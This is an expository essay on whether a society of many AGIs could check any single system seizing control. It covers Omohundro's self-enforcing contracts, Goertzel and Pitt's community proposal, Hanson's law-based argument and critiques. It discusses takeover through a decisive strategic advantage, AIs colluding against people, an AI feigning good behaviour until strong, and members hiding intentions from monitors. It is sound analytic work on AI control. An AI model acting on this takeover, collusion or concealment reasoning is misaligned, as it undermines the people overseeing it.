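# Many cooperating AGIs as a check on any single system seizing control

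## The question and the ideas it rests on

People who expect machines to match human intelligence have long disagreed about whether people would be safer with one such system or many. Some want one project to build and guard a single system with great care, before anyone careless builds one. Others want many systems of about equal strength, operating among people and their institutions, so that if one goes wrong the rest can stop it.

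The dispute took shape between about 2008 and 2013, when nobody had built anything like an AGI. The participants argued from economics, evolutionary biology, game theory and the design of their own programs, using a small set of terms, several of which they had coined.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can do about the full range of human intellectual work. A program that could learn chess, draft a contract and then plan a laboratory experiment, as a capable person might, would be an AGI, but one that only plays chess would not, however well it plays.

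An AI is aligned if it pursues the goals that its makers, or people at large, intend. A hospital scheduling system meant to get patients treated sooner is misaligned if it shortens the waiting list by removing untreated patients, even if the list ends up as short as it would be if they had been treated.

The Friendly AI research programme aims to ensure, before an AI becomes powerful, that its goals are reliably good for people. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, credit the term to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute and complain that nobody has defined it precisely. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, give the Institute's definition: an AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while it improves itself. Their example is Gandhi, who does not want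 to kill people and would therefore refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. Likewise, an AI that wished people well and could foresee the effects of rewriting itself should refuse any rewrite that would remove that wish. On this view, the designer must find, among possible minds, one that prefers to be Friendly, because adding a conscience to a mind that prefers something else would not be enough. They hoped to guarantee only the AI's motives. Similarly, nobody could prove by inspecting Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but an inspector could see that it searched for winning positions.

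The stability clause is there because of recursive self-improvement, in which each version of an AI is better than the last at designing its successor. In the classic statement of the idea, from 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design an even better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes this as a chain of AIs, each of which creates a successor better than itself at AI research.

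Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, illustrated the difference that recursion makes with a bond. If the owner spends the interest, the total return grows in a straight line, *y = mt*, where *m* is the rate of interest and *t* is time. If the owner puts the interest into more bonds, growth depends on how much there already is:

*dy/dt = my*, which has the solution *y = e^(mt)*.

At 10% a year, one pound earns five pounds over fifty years if the owner spends the interest. If the owner reinvests it continuously, the pound grows to *e^5*, or about 148 pounds. For an AI, *y* would be its capability and the reinvestment would be its work on its own design. The comparison gives no value for *m*, however, and no reason to think *m* stays constant. Yudkowsky and colleagues acknowledge that each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but that researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

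A hard takeoff is a rise from about human level to far beyond it in days or weeks, too fast for others to respond. For example, a laboratory's system might be as good as its own engineers on the first of the month and, by the thirtieth, do work that no institution on Earth could follow. A soft takeoff, as LessWrong Wiki's *AI takeoff* uses the term, takes years or decades, perhaps because the learning demands more than the hardware can provide, or because the AI has to wait for feedback from the real world. Recursive self-improvement could in principle produce either, since "hard" and "soft" describe the speed of a takeoff and not its mechanism.

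The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and used it for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to thwart would each be a singleton. A government of the whole Earth would not be one if independent space colonies lay within reach.

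Bostrom's definition of a singleton is broader than it looks. A singleton can contain many kinds of independent agents pursuing their own ends, much as a liberal state does, and a machine singleton might do so little that the inhabitants hardly noticed it. It also doesn't need a centre. Bostrom would count a moral code as a singleton if it became universal and was prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the world. Such a code could spread if its followers favoured one another and monitored compliance well enough that holding out had no advantage. The choice between one and many is therefore not clear-cut. A society of AGIs (a population of separate AGIs of roughly equal power that deal with one another and with people) might enforce one set of rules on every member, and would then be close to a singleton with many parts. People in this debate who warn against a singleton usually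 mean the narrower kind, with one mind or one project at the top.

Bostrom saw both advantages and disadvantages in a singleton. Any singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races or a race to colonise space that wastes the resources being competed for. But failures are less dangerous in smaller units. When one state adopts a ruinous economic system, its competitors may overtake it, its people may emigrate, and its reformers can point to better-run neighbours. A bad singleton would face none of these checks. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

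A multipolar world is one in which several powerful systems or groups exist and none can dominate the rest, as neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could dominate the other during the Cold War. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, adds two conditions: the AIs must have different goals, and none may be able to destroy or control another. Ten thousand copies of one AI with the same goal would fail the first condition. A multipolar world may also be temporary. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) describes a version in which something external, such as a treaty, halts every agent before any gets far enough ahead to dominate, but a singleton could still emerge later if the balance of power shifts.

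A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to take complete control against all opposition. Bostrom first used the phrase in this sense in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, having written of a "decisive lead" in 2005. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* sets a stricter test, requiring an effective answer to every move an opponent could make. A government would meet that test if its AI could disable every rival's weapons and data centres in one morning, leaving them unable to respond. The United States of the late 1940s would not have met it because, as Wu points out, it had the atomic bomb before the Soviet Union but its lead was too small to give it dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) discusses one obvious use of such an advantage, which is to shut down every other AI programme by force and so make the lead permanent. The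 holder could use the advantage to create a singleton but might choose not to, though Bostrom doubted that it would decline.

### The people

The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wanted Friendly AI worked out before anyone built a system able to improve itself. Yudkowsky and colleagues feared an indifferent AI more than a malicious one. An AI that had a use for the planet's energy and no particular concern for people could leave them without the means to live, and it might feign good behavior until it was strong enough to stop.

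Ben Goertzel chaired the AGI company Novamente, founded a series of academic conferences on AGI, and led OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. He wanted AGI developed publicly, with many people teaching it, and he wanted it soon, before groups that cared less about ethics had the technical means to rush ahead. He and Pitt thought Friendliness probably couldn't be guaranteed, so in 2012 they made nine suggestions for improving the odds of it. One was a mutually supportive community of AGIs that could correct a wayward member.

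They took that idea from Steve Omohundro, who ran a firm called Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto and belongs to neither camp entirely. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that AIs with harmless goals may still do harm, because any sufficiently advanced system will tend to improve itself and to act on certain other "drives" unless its designers counteract them. The Singularity Institute cited that paper in making its own case. In February 2009 he gave a talk to a Bay Area AI group. In the slides, *Creating a Cooperative Future*, Omohundro (2009) called for a world of many AIs governed by social contracts that the participants themselves enforce, that hold up against malice, accidental runaway, collusion and deception, and that preserve human rights and property rights. His simplest example of a contract that enforces itself is driving on the right. Once everyone does it, nobody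 gains by doing otherwise, and changing sides takes a coordinated effort like the one Sweden made in September 1967.

Robin Hanson, an economist who had modelled growth under machine intelligence, approached the subject as a forecaster. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that he expected the arrival of AI to resemble the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or longer. He argued this at length against Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008. Bostrom, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted concepts precise enough to compare such futures, and he took the risks of a world without central coordination as seriously as the risks of a bad ruler.

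These people shared several beliefs despite their heated argument. In January 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, opened a written exchange with Goertzel by listing what he took to be common ground: AGI is likely this century, it will transform the world completely whether the takeoff is slow or hard, it could be an existential risk or the best thing ever to happen to humanity, and a good result will take careful effort (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012, *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*). The argument was over what that effort should involve.

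### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Whether many AIs would keep one another in check depends on how they would treat each other, and for that both camps turned to game theory. Its standard model of the temptation to cheat is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each can stay silent, which counts as cooperating with the other suspect, or inform on the other, which counts as defecting. Neither knows what the other will do. Scoring each outcome so that a higher number is better for the player, with A's score first in each pair:

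| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting earns A one more point in either case, so game theorists say that defection dominates. This holds even if A thinks B is probably trustworthy. If B cooperates with probability *p*, A expects 2*p* from cooperating and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from defecting, which is one point more for every value of *p*. The same is true for B, so both defect and score 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Neither player has made a mistake, and neither could have done better by changing its choice alone.

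Two AGIs that have agreed to split a supply of computing power could be in this position, with each better off taking more than its share whatever the other does. The result depends heavily on the game being "one-shot", meaning that the players meet only once. It also assumes that neither can see the other's reasoning in advance and that nobody punishes cheating. Much of the case for a society of AGIs consists of reasons to think that at least one of these assumptions would fail in dealings among AIs.

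In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "cooperate" means cooperate with the other player, which outsiders may not welcome. In the original story, the public would rather the suspects informed on each other. If the two players are AIs deciding whether to report each other's misconduct to people, mutual cooperation is what people should fear. This is called collusion, in which AIs cooperate with one another against the interests of the people they are meant to serve. A proof that advanced AIs would escape the dilemma would therefore be good news if the dilemma were a war between them, but not if people were relying on them to inform on each other.

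### What the two sides dispute

Four disagreements run through the debate. The oldest is whether one system can outgrow the rest. If a hard takeoff can give one AGI a decisive strategic advantage, its former equals cannot check it, however well disposed they may be. The second is whether AIs of similar strength would restrain one another or collude if no system can pull away. The third, based on Bostrom's worry about evolutionary pressure, is whether competition would gradually erode AIs' values. AIs that spend effort on being good to people may lose ground to AIs that do not, until few of the first kind remain. The fourth is whether even a stable balance among AIs, with no takeover and no collusion, would protect people, who would be by far the weakest party.

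## The proposal that a community of AGIs would correct its own members

AIs will restrain one another only if each has some reason to join in, and Omohundro tried to supply one in a talk in February 2009. He pictured a mixed population of humans, AIs and hybrids, some designed to be cooperative and others not, so the social contracts he called for could not rest on goodwill. According to a summary published by his firm, Self-Aware Systems, he told an audience in Palo Alto in May 2009 that such contracts were possible even for systems not built to cooperate, provided the contracts were self-stabilising and self-enforcing.

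He took his model from biology. Over the history of life, small units have repeatedly joined into larger ones: molecules into compartments, single cells into organisms, solitary animals into colonies. Each time, a part could benefit at the expense of the whole, so each new level needed a way to keep its parts in line. Animals have immune systems to fight cancer, and human societies have police and courts to deal with criminals. By the same reasoning, if an AGI began copying itself onto every computer it could reach, the other AGIs would act against it as an immune system acts against a tumour.

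The comparison with an immune system shows that a large collection of parts can police itself without a ruler, since no cell is in charge. It is weaker evidence that a society of AGIs would do so. Immune systems work as well as they do because, over hundreds of millions of years, animals with poor ones left fewer descendants. There would probably be only one society of AGIs, and its policing would have to work without such a history of selection.

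Omohundro expected that people would have to design the mechanism deliberately. He wrote in his slides that they would need AIs to design these systems, and would therefore have to trust those AIs. By 2011 he proposed to address this problem in stages, starting with deliberately limited AIs. Builders would prove mathematically that these AIs ran only on specified hardware, used only specified resources and shut down reliably under specified conditions. The limited AIs would then help design a global "immune system" against accidents and malicious systems.

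### How the members would enforce the contract

In Omohundro's scheme, the members monitor one another and groups of them enforce the rules. He also wanted to limit the power of any individual. Among ten equal AGIs, a member that breaks the rules faces nine others. Once a member is more powerful than the other nine combined, they can no longer stop it, so the contract has to limit its power before then.

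A cap on individuals does not stop six members from acting as one, which is why Omohundro added that the contract must prevent "certain kinds of collusion". It cannot prevent every kind, because some goals require joint action, as when nine AGIs stop a tenth or when Sweden changed sides of the road. The contract would have to allow members to combine against a rule-breaker and forbid them to combine against anyone else, including people. Omohundro gave no test in his slides for distinguishing permitted from forbidden combinations.

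Two further items on his list, "watching the watchers" and "punishing non-punishers", deal with members that leave the work to others. Suppose one of ten AGIs seizes extra computing power, and each of the other nine loses 2 units as a result. Stopping it takes at least eight of the nine, and each one that helps uses 1 unit. If the other eight are already helping, the ninth saves 1 unit by staying out and still gets the benefit. But if every member reasons that way, nobody acts, and each of the nine loses 2 units instead of 1.

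A fine of 2 units for staying out makes helping the better choice, because a member who helps loses 1 unit and a member who stays out loses 2. But someone has to collect the fine, and each member would rather leave that to the others too. This regress ends only if members also punish anyone who fails to punish a rule-breaker. Once every member expects the others to follow this rule, none gains by stopping. Nothing compels them to start following it before they have that expectation.

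A rule of this kind would sustain a bad social contract as firmly as a good one. Omohundro noted that some social contracts go against the preferences of every member. Ten AGIs that each preferred to treat people well could, in principle, hold one another to a harsh policy because each expected the others to punish leniency.

Members also need to know what the others intend. Omohundro listed "revealable source code and utility functions" for this purpose, along with escrow agents with provable limits. A utility function is the formula by which an agent ranks possible outcomes. Two AGIs might each give their code to an escrow agent, which would check one property, such as whether either would seize the other's hardware if it could, then report yes or no and erase both copies. No general method can settle such questions for every possible program, so members would have to write their code in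 a form that allowed a proof. The monitoring would detect only what the contract specified, and members could keep everything else private. The same openness could also help AGIs bargain with one another at people's expense.

### Whether the members must be equals

Goertzel and Pitt credit Omohundro with an argument about "roughly equally powerful agents", but his own material also considers unequal ones. On one slide of a talk, he asked whether two entities of different power could coexist, and whether the side with more matter and energy simply wins. In the talk's summary, he tentatively answered that some range of weaker entities appears able to coexist with stronger ones.

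His reason comes from the theory of computation. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but very hard to find. A weak entity could exploit that gap by making its own structure and behaviour take few resources to run but many for an enemy to sense, store and predict. In encryption, for example, each binary digit that a defender adds to a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. An attacker with a million times the defender's computing power loses its whole advantage if the defender adds twenty digits, since 2^20 is a little over a million.

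If both sides fight this way, each uses up its resources on puzzles that the other has set. Omohundro called this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thought it would give both sides a reason to negotiate peace. He also used limits on computing power to explain cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The argument is weaker for physical things than for secrets, because an enemy that cannot read a data centre may still be able to cut its power. Omohundro's slides include the heading "energy encryption", which suggests that he hoped to extend the idea to matter and energy. He gave no figure for how much weaker a party could be and still survive.

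The difference affects what the proposal could do for people. Parity among AGIs protects AGIs from one another, but people would not be their equals. Omohundro's question about unequal powers at least covers people's position, even if his answer is sketchy. His cap on individual power would bring the strongest members closer to parity without strengthening the weakest.

### Goertzel and Pitt's version

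The seventh of Goertzel and Pitt's nine suggestions is simpler. They claimed that if one member of a society of AGIs with roughly similar ethics "starts to go 'off the rails'", the others will be in a position to correct it. The members would act because they cared about the same things, and the suggestion doesn't mention contracts, fines or caps.

They then considered the objection that a community of AGIs might count as one AGI with a community-like design inside, which would make their suggestion only a guess about which internal designs are safest. They replied that the situation is different once the AGIs live among people and are part of the "Global Brain", a name that the cybernetician Francis Heylighen and others use for the whole system of humans, computers, data stores and networks. There, a population of AGIs could consistently present themselves to people and to ordinary software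 as separate entities. Goertzel and Pitt did not explain why that would make anyone safer. One plausible reason is that, with several AGIs, a person who distrusted one's advice could ask another. But this would help only if the AGIs were in fact separate and did not merely present themselves that way. A few paragraphs later, they acknowledged that the distinction between an individual and a community might turn out not to mean much.

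The shared ethics would come from teaching and consultation. In their own project, OpenCog, they planned to have human players teach AI characters in a game world by rewarding and reproaching them. For an AGI's highest goals, they wanted to draw on long exchanges between people who disagree deeply. These would be modeled on a method that had helped South Africa end apartheid peacefully, in which opponents work through possible futures together in detail. They called the hoped-for result Coherent Blended Volition because it would keep the essentials of each view rather than average them. They thought it more feasible than Yudkowsky's idea of having software work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

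If this worked perfectly, even a lone AGI would be safe, so the community matters as protection against one member's values drifting. It protects much less if the shared values are wrong, since the other members would have no reason to object.

### The hard takeoff and the immune response

Goertzel and Pitt conceded the proposal's largest gap, writing that a society of AGIs is "no protection against a single member undergoing a 'hard takeoff'" while that member's ethics shift at the same time.

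They hoped that two things would soften this. First, the rebel starts as one node in a "largely homogeneous" community, with no special abilities, and has to overcome the others while they still hold most of the resources and can mount "an immune response or social reprisal". Second, change might be slow enough for the community to notice and respond. Elsewhere in the paper they proposed to gain that time by building AGIs with a strong motivation to consult people and other AGIs whenever they modify themselves. They called this almost the opposite of "AI boxing", in which developers keep an AGI in a closed environment with little outside contact. They accepted that consultation might slow self-improvement. They also thought starting serious work early would keep the pace down, because the same ideas yield slower progress on older hardware and tools.

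The consultation rule is a motivation inside each AGI, and they feared that an AGI's motivations could change. A member that had stopped caring about people might also stop consulting them, and they did not discuss this limit.

If the AGIs are alike, no member starts with an advantage, but they are also more likely to all make the same mistake. Suppose a community has ten AGIs, each with a 5% chance of going wrong. If their failures are independent, the chance that six or more go wrong, leaving the good ones in a minority, is about three in a million. If all ten share a design, and one flaw in it makes them fail together, the chance is 5%, which is no better than having a single AGI. A real community would fall somewhere between these figures, closer to the second the more alike its members are.

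### What file-sharing and Bitcoin can show

OpenCog ran mostly on one machine, but some developers wanted to spread it across cloud services or volunteers' computers, as SETI@home did to search for signals from space. Goertzel and Pitt worried that someone might then feed it knowledge meant to corrupt it, so they looked at how existing networks guard against members who misbehave. BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, faces a similar problem with users who download and never share, and its client programs guard against them. Bitcoin uses cryptography to make payments safe without a central bank. Goertzel and Pitt observed that both networks stay healthy as long as most nodes behave as the original design intended, and that in a very large network any one individual has an "exceedingly small" chance of taking over enough of it.

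The mathematics of Bitcoin gives a more exact idea of what "most" means. Computers on the network compete to add blocks of transactions to a shared record. A cheat who wants to rewrite the record has to produce an alternative version faster than the honest computers extend the real one. If the honest computers have a share *p* of the total computing power and the cheat has the remainder, *q*, the cheat's chance of ever catching up from *z* blocks behind is

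*(q/p)^z*, when *q* is smaller than *p*.

A cheat who is six blocks behind and holds 10% of the power has about a two in a million chance of catching up. The chance is about 0.6% with 30% of the power and about 30% with 45%. With half or more, the cheat is certain to catch up eventually. The number of honest participants matters only because of the power they hold, so a thousand well-behaved AGIs would be no safer than ten if one member came to control half the power. The comparison therefore supports the claim that a community could resist a rogue member of ordinary size, but it doesn't show that the community could resist one that keeps gaining power.

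Misbehavior is also easier to detect in BitTorrent and Bitcoin than it would be in a society of AGIs. A BitTorrent client can measure how much another has uploaded, and any computer can verify a Bitcoin signature. To tell whether an AGI is becoming dangerous, the others would have to judge its intentions, if possible before it acts.

### Reading one another's minds

Goertzel and Pitt therefore thought that a community of AGIs would regulate itself better if its members could easily inspect and understand much of one another's minds. This gave them a reason to prefer AGIs that hold their knowledge in explicit form. Their ideal example was Cyc, a long-running project to write down common-sense knowledge as logical statements in a standard vocabulary. If one copy of Cyc planned to hide something from its operators, another copy could read the plan as a set of statements. Goertzel and Pitt acknowledged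 that most AGI researchers doubted this approach could produce advanced AGI with a practical amount of computing.

OpenCog's design was a compromise between two ways of storing knowledge. It would keep some as logical statements, each with a degree of uncertainty, and the rest as patterns of activity across a network, something like a neural network that recalls a memory by settling into a stable state. Another AGI could read the statements fairly directly, but not the patterns.

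They had planned a translation scheme for the patterns, called Psynese, which would render one OpenCog's private thoughts in the mental language of another. They had not built it, and in his January 2012 dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel estimated that perhaps 50% of the whole OpenCog design was implemented. They expected translation to be difficult because each AGI would form many new concepts from its own experience, and some of these might have no compact equivalent in shared symbols. An AGI that had managed a port for a year, for example, might recognise a certain kind of congestion from thousands of remembered cases. To pass that concept to an AGI that had never seen a port, Psynese would have to convey something close to the experience itself.

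If other AGIs can check only the thoughts that translate, a member with bad intentions has reason to hide those intentions in the thoughts that don't. A partial translator might still catch members that drifted without meaning to deceive. Goertzel and Pitt claimed only that a mechanism like Psynese would be very helpful to the community's ethical stability.

### The conditions

Most of the conditions the proposal needs appear in the paper, spread across several sections. The table lists the conditions and the consequence if each one fails.

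| Condition | Status in Goertzel and Pitt's paper | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rough parity of power | Stated, and credited to Omohundro | One member can ignore the rest |
| Similar ethics, and good ones | Similarity stated, goodness assumed | The others see nothing to correct |
| Minds that others can read | Stated as a help, not a necessity | The others learn of bad intentions from their effects |
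| A well-behaved majority | Stated for networks such as Bitcoin, assumed for AGIs | The majority "corrects" the well-behaved members |
| Slow early self-improvement, with people involved | Stated as a separate suggestion | Correction comes too late |

Nothing in the proposal ensures that most AGIs would be benevolent. Goertzel and Pitt favoured open-source development, partly because they distrusted any elite that claimed to know what was best for everyone. But open code lets anyone copy an AGI and alter it, and they recognised that a malevolent group might do so. They noted that terrorist groups make little use of the dangerous technical knowledge that is already public, apparently because few of their members can turn published research into working systems. They admitted that nobody could say how far this protection extends. It would probably be weaker with AGI than with other technologies,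 since a capable AGI could supply the engineering skill that such groups lack.

### Goertzel's own doubts

Goertzel did not bring up the community idea in his exchange with Muehlhauser, though it was a good opportunity to defend it. The exchange ran through the first months of 2012, as the paper was coming out. Goertzel instead defended upbringing as a safeguard. He recalled that Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute had told his students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity, since a mind picked at random would almost never be friendly to people. Goertzel answered that nobody proposed to pick at random. He wanted to build a mind with friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture, then "raise this AGI mind in a caring way and integrate it into society". Muehlhauser conceded that the Institute had never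 published a clear, formal argument for Salamon's stronger claim, at least not one that satisfied him.

The two also discussed Omohundro's "basic AI drives", which include self-protection and acquiring resources. Goertzel thought the argument for these drives held only in a world with "a population of distinct AIs competing for resources", and he doubted the future would look like that. He offered the "mindplex" as an alternative, a network of minds with less individuality than human minds. The network would be aware of itself both as a group and as its individual members.

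The community proposal is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. If the members of a mindplex shared most of their thoughts, a corruption in one could spread to the others before any of them was independent enough to object. If the future instead contained many distinct AGIs, as the proposal requires, Goertzel's own reasoning implies that any competition for resources among them would bring in the drives he otherwise dismissed. He could reply that AGIs with shared ethics would not compete in the relevant way, but then the protection would come almost entirely from their ethics, and having many AGIs would add little.

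### Sotala and Yampolskiy's assessment

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), a survey by Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. It sorted proposals into actions for society, external constraints on an AGI, and internal constraints that its designers build into it. It listed mutual policing as an external constraint, under the heading "AGI enforcement", alongside Stuart Armstrong's idea that a chain of AIs, each slightly cleverer than the one below, would let people vouch for a superintelligence at the top. J. Storrs Hall had also expected a great variety of AGIs, with the moral ones keeping the unsafe ones in check.

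They saw an advantage in having AGIs police their equals, because then nobody has to control a mind more intelligent than their own. A worldwide network of mildly superintelligent AGIs might detect a takeoff early and stop it, and would be better placed than people to do so. But they pointed out that whether a takeoff counts as hard depends on the observer. Even a network a hundred times as intelligent as humanity could face a more sophisticated AGI whose takeoff was too fast for it.

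Their main objection was that AGIs could police an occasional bad member, but not a majority with flawed programming. The greatest challenge would be to ensure that most of the AGIs were safe and did not unite against people. That would require already knowing how to build a safe AGI, so they considered enforcement a variant of the internal-constraint proposals and not an independent one. They took much the same view of plans to integrate AGIs into society, which they thought also needed a soft takeoff. This is a demanding requirement, because they defined a hard takeoff as any that gave an AGI control of the world within a few years. They argued that a good enough design could turn out well even in a hard takeoff, so the effort should go into the design. They did not list enforcement among the most promising approaches.

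This argument is strong against offering a community as a substitute for making AGIs safe, but less persuasive as a reason to set the community aside. Early in the same survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy insist that making some AGIs safe is not enough, and that any solution must also ensure that nearly all the others are safe or unable to do serious harm. A design for a safe AGI does not deal with an unsafe one that somebody else has built. Mutual policing is meant to do that, and it does not require every design to be perfect, because the well-behaved members need only be strong enough together to contain the rest.

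## Law and trade among many AIs, and the place of people in them

Goertzel and Pitt's community protects people only if most of its members have good values. In his case for many AIs, Robin Hanson argued that AIs that have to deal with one another will need courts, contracts and property, and that the same rules can protect people whatever values the AIs have.

### Hanson's argument from law

Hanson had held versions of this view since the mid-1990s. In an August 1996 mailing-list exchange, he called legal and military deterrence robust ways of preventing violence. In *Thinking about the future*, Bostrom (1996) asked whether Hanson really meant that a somewhat malicious superhuman AI would leave people alone because harming them was illegal and the police would come and get it.

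Hanson's *Prefer Law To Values* (2009) is the fullest short statement of the case for relying on law. He wrote it after a workshop where most of two dozen experts agreed that future robots must have the right values, which he thought missed the larger point. He asked readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. He thought most would look for a place where they could prosper and where the law kept theft and violence in check, rather than compare citizens' answers to a survey of values.

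Hanson reasoned that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, people should want them to be capable and law-abiding, because such robots make good trading partners. Once robots are far ahead, he expected people to be more like retirees choosing where to live, who have few skills to sell and need their neighbours to respect their savings. He thought that in a very rich economy even modest savings would buy a comfortable life. All this depends on robots using the same law among themselves as they use with people, so that a robot that robbed a person would weaken a rule that also protected it.

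Hanson said little about why powerful AIs would keep enforcing such a law, but *Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives a reason. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes until a stronger one forms, and the fighting harms everyone. Under law, each member of a large group commits in advance to side with the victim of any attack, so a thief faces the whole group. Anyone who wants to overturn this has to recruit a majority in secret, and everyone approached has a reason to report the plot, since the group may punish those who knew and kept quiet.

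Suppose there are a hundred AIs of equal power, a plotter needs fifty recruits, and each AI approached has a 5% chance of reporting the plot. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^50, or about 8%. With only three AIs, the plotter needs one recruit, and the chance that nobody reports the plot is 95%. This check doesn't depend on the AIs being kind, but it needs many of them and, like Omohundro's contracts, fails if one can overpower the rest.

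Hanson's *Chalmers Reply #2*, a later comment on a paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, named the contracts that he thought mattered most. Older generations could save for retirement and pay younger ones to maintain particular loyalties. Courts would enforce these deals along with all other contracts, and AIs would hesitate to break them for fear of unravelling the contract law on which their own dealings depended. Chalmers's ideal was an AI that people could prove would always have benign values and build only successors that shared them. Hanson thought contracts were easier and safer, and noted that they had many successful precedents, though he agreed that they might not work in every scenario.

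An anonymous commenter on Hanson's 2009 post objected that fair markets had only ever existed where something stopped the most powerful from cheating, so a law meant to protect anyone must include effective ways to prevent power from becoming centralised.

### Rivals that hold one another to account

David Brin, a science-fiction writer trained in astrophysics, had worked on that problem in human politics. In his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, he argued that cameras and databases would spread regardless of the law, and that it mattered who had access to them. If only the police and large companies have access, they gain power over everyone else, but if citizens can look back, each side can expose the other's abuses. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability. He thinks courts, science, markets and elections all work this way, because rivals in each have a motive to find one another's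 mistakes. On his blog, Brin (2018) complained that many purist defenders of markets really want a new cabal of owners to decide who gets what.

Brin applied the idea to AI in a 2023 *Wired* article, *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*. Someone facing a clever hostile lawyer can hire another clever lawyer without knowing as much law as either. Brin proposed that people likewise set AIs to watch other AIs and reward those that report misconduct. This only works if each AI is a distinct individual with something to lose. An AI that can copy itself freely, or disappear and come back under another name, has no reputation to protect. He therefore wanted every AI to have a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware, and wanted others to refuse to deal with any AI that lacked one.

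The lawyer comparison is helpful, but it assumes a court. Two lawyers check each other because both must persuade a judge whom neither controls, and because the client can tell who won. If AIs also become the judges, a person with an AI advocate is relying on the honesty of the whole system. Brin's proposal is strongest while people still run the courts and give out the rewards.

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies advanced technology, had recommended Hanson's post on its blog. In *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of the institute's book *Gaming the Future*, Mark Miller, Allison Duettmann and others developed a similar view into a programme. They treat civilisation as a kind of superintelligence because it combines the knowledge of many specialists. They think it broadly serves human interests because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation. They would extend its rules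 to AIs rather than replace it with one AGI, however well designed.

Foresight's model is the US Constitution. Its framers gave each official as little power as the job required and set up institutions with opposing interests to check one another. They accepted slower government because they cared more about avoiding tyranny than about governing well. Foresight's equivalent for AI is a large number of specialised systems, each with only the permissions its task needs and each small compared with the rest. An AI that depends on thousands of others for what it wants has an interest in keeping the rules that let it deal with them. In Foresight's view, an AI's drives to survive and to gather resources do no harm if it can satisfy them only by voluntary exchange.

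They had another reason to avoid a single dominant AGI. Several countries have nuclear weapons, and a government that expected a rival's AGI to take over the world soon would have reason to attack first. It could attack even if AGI were impossible, as long as it believed the threat was real.

The Foresight group accepted that the plan would fail if one entity grew to nearly the size of the rest of the world. They relied on comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything, and did not claim that AIs would always need people as workers.

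Suppose an AI can produce 100 designs or 100 meals in an hour, and a person can produce a tenth of a design or one meal. The AI gives up one design for each meal it makes, and the person gives up only a tenth of a design, so both gain if the person cooks meals and sells them to the AI for half a design each. But the AI will never give more than one design for a meal, because it can make one itself in 36 seconds. An hour of the person's work is therefore worth at most 36 seconds of the AI's time. If the land and energy that keep the person alive could run the AI for longer than that, the AI would gain more by taking them than by trading. Comparative advantage makes some trade worthwhile, but the law has to prohibit the AI from taking those resources.

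Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a blog post replying to the Foresight book, accepted much of the book's argument but doubted that its proposals would be enough. It argued that the US Constitution works because politicians have a limited ability to collude, whereas AIs will probably cooperate better with one another than with people. Cats get people to feed them and pay their vets, but they have no influence when people agree among themselves to have cats spayed. A better balance of power among humans does little for chimpanzees. The post concluded that checks and balances among AIs would "at best leave humans in a precarious position".

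### Whether the AIs would leave people out

Several sources object that AIs could keep the law among themselves and exclude people from it. Carl Shulman raised an early form of this objection in November 2008. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, or "ems", computer copies of particular human brains. According to the summary by MinibearRex (2012), Shulman argued in *"Evicting" brain emulations* that slightly better models would keep outcompeting older ones, which would then lose the hardware they ran on. The losers would be unhappy, and if they were also smarter, faster and more united than biological people, they could be very dangerous. Strict enforcement of property rights would therefore create a group with strong reason to overturn those rights.

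Shulman (2010), in *Whole brain emulation and the evolution of superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Their capacities and internal coordination could raise the risk that they would override human values. This undermines the argument that a plot needing many AIs would be hard to keep secret. If fifty of the hundred AIs are copies that act as one, a plotter can gain their support by persuading one mind, and risks exposure only once in doing so.

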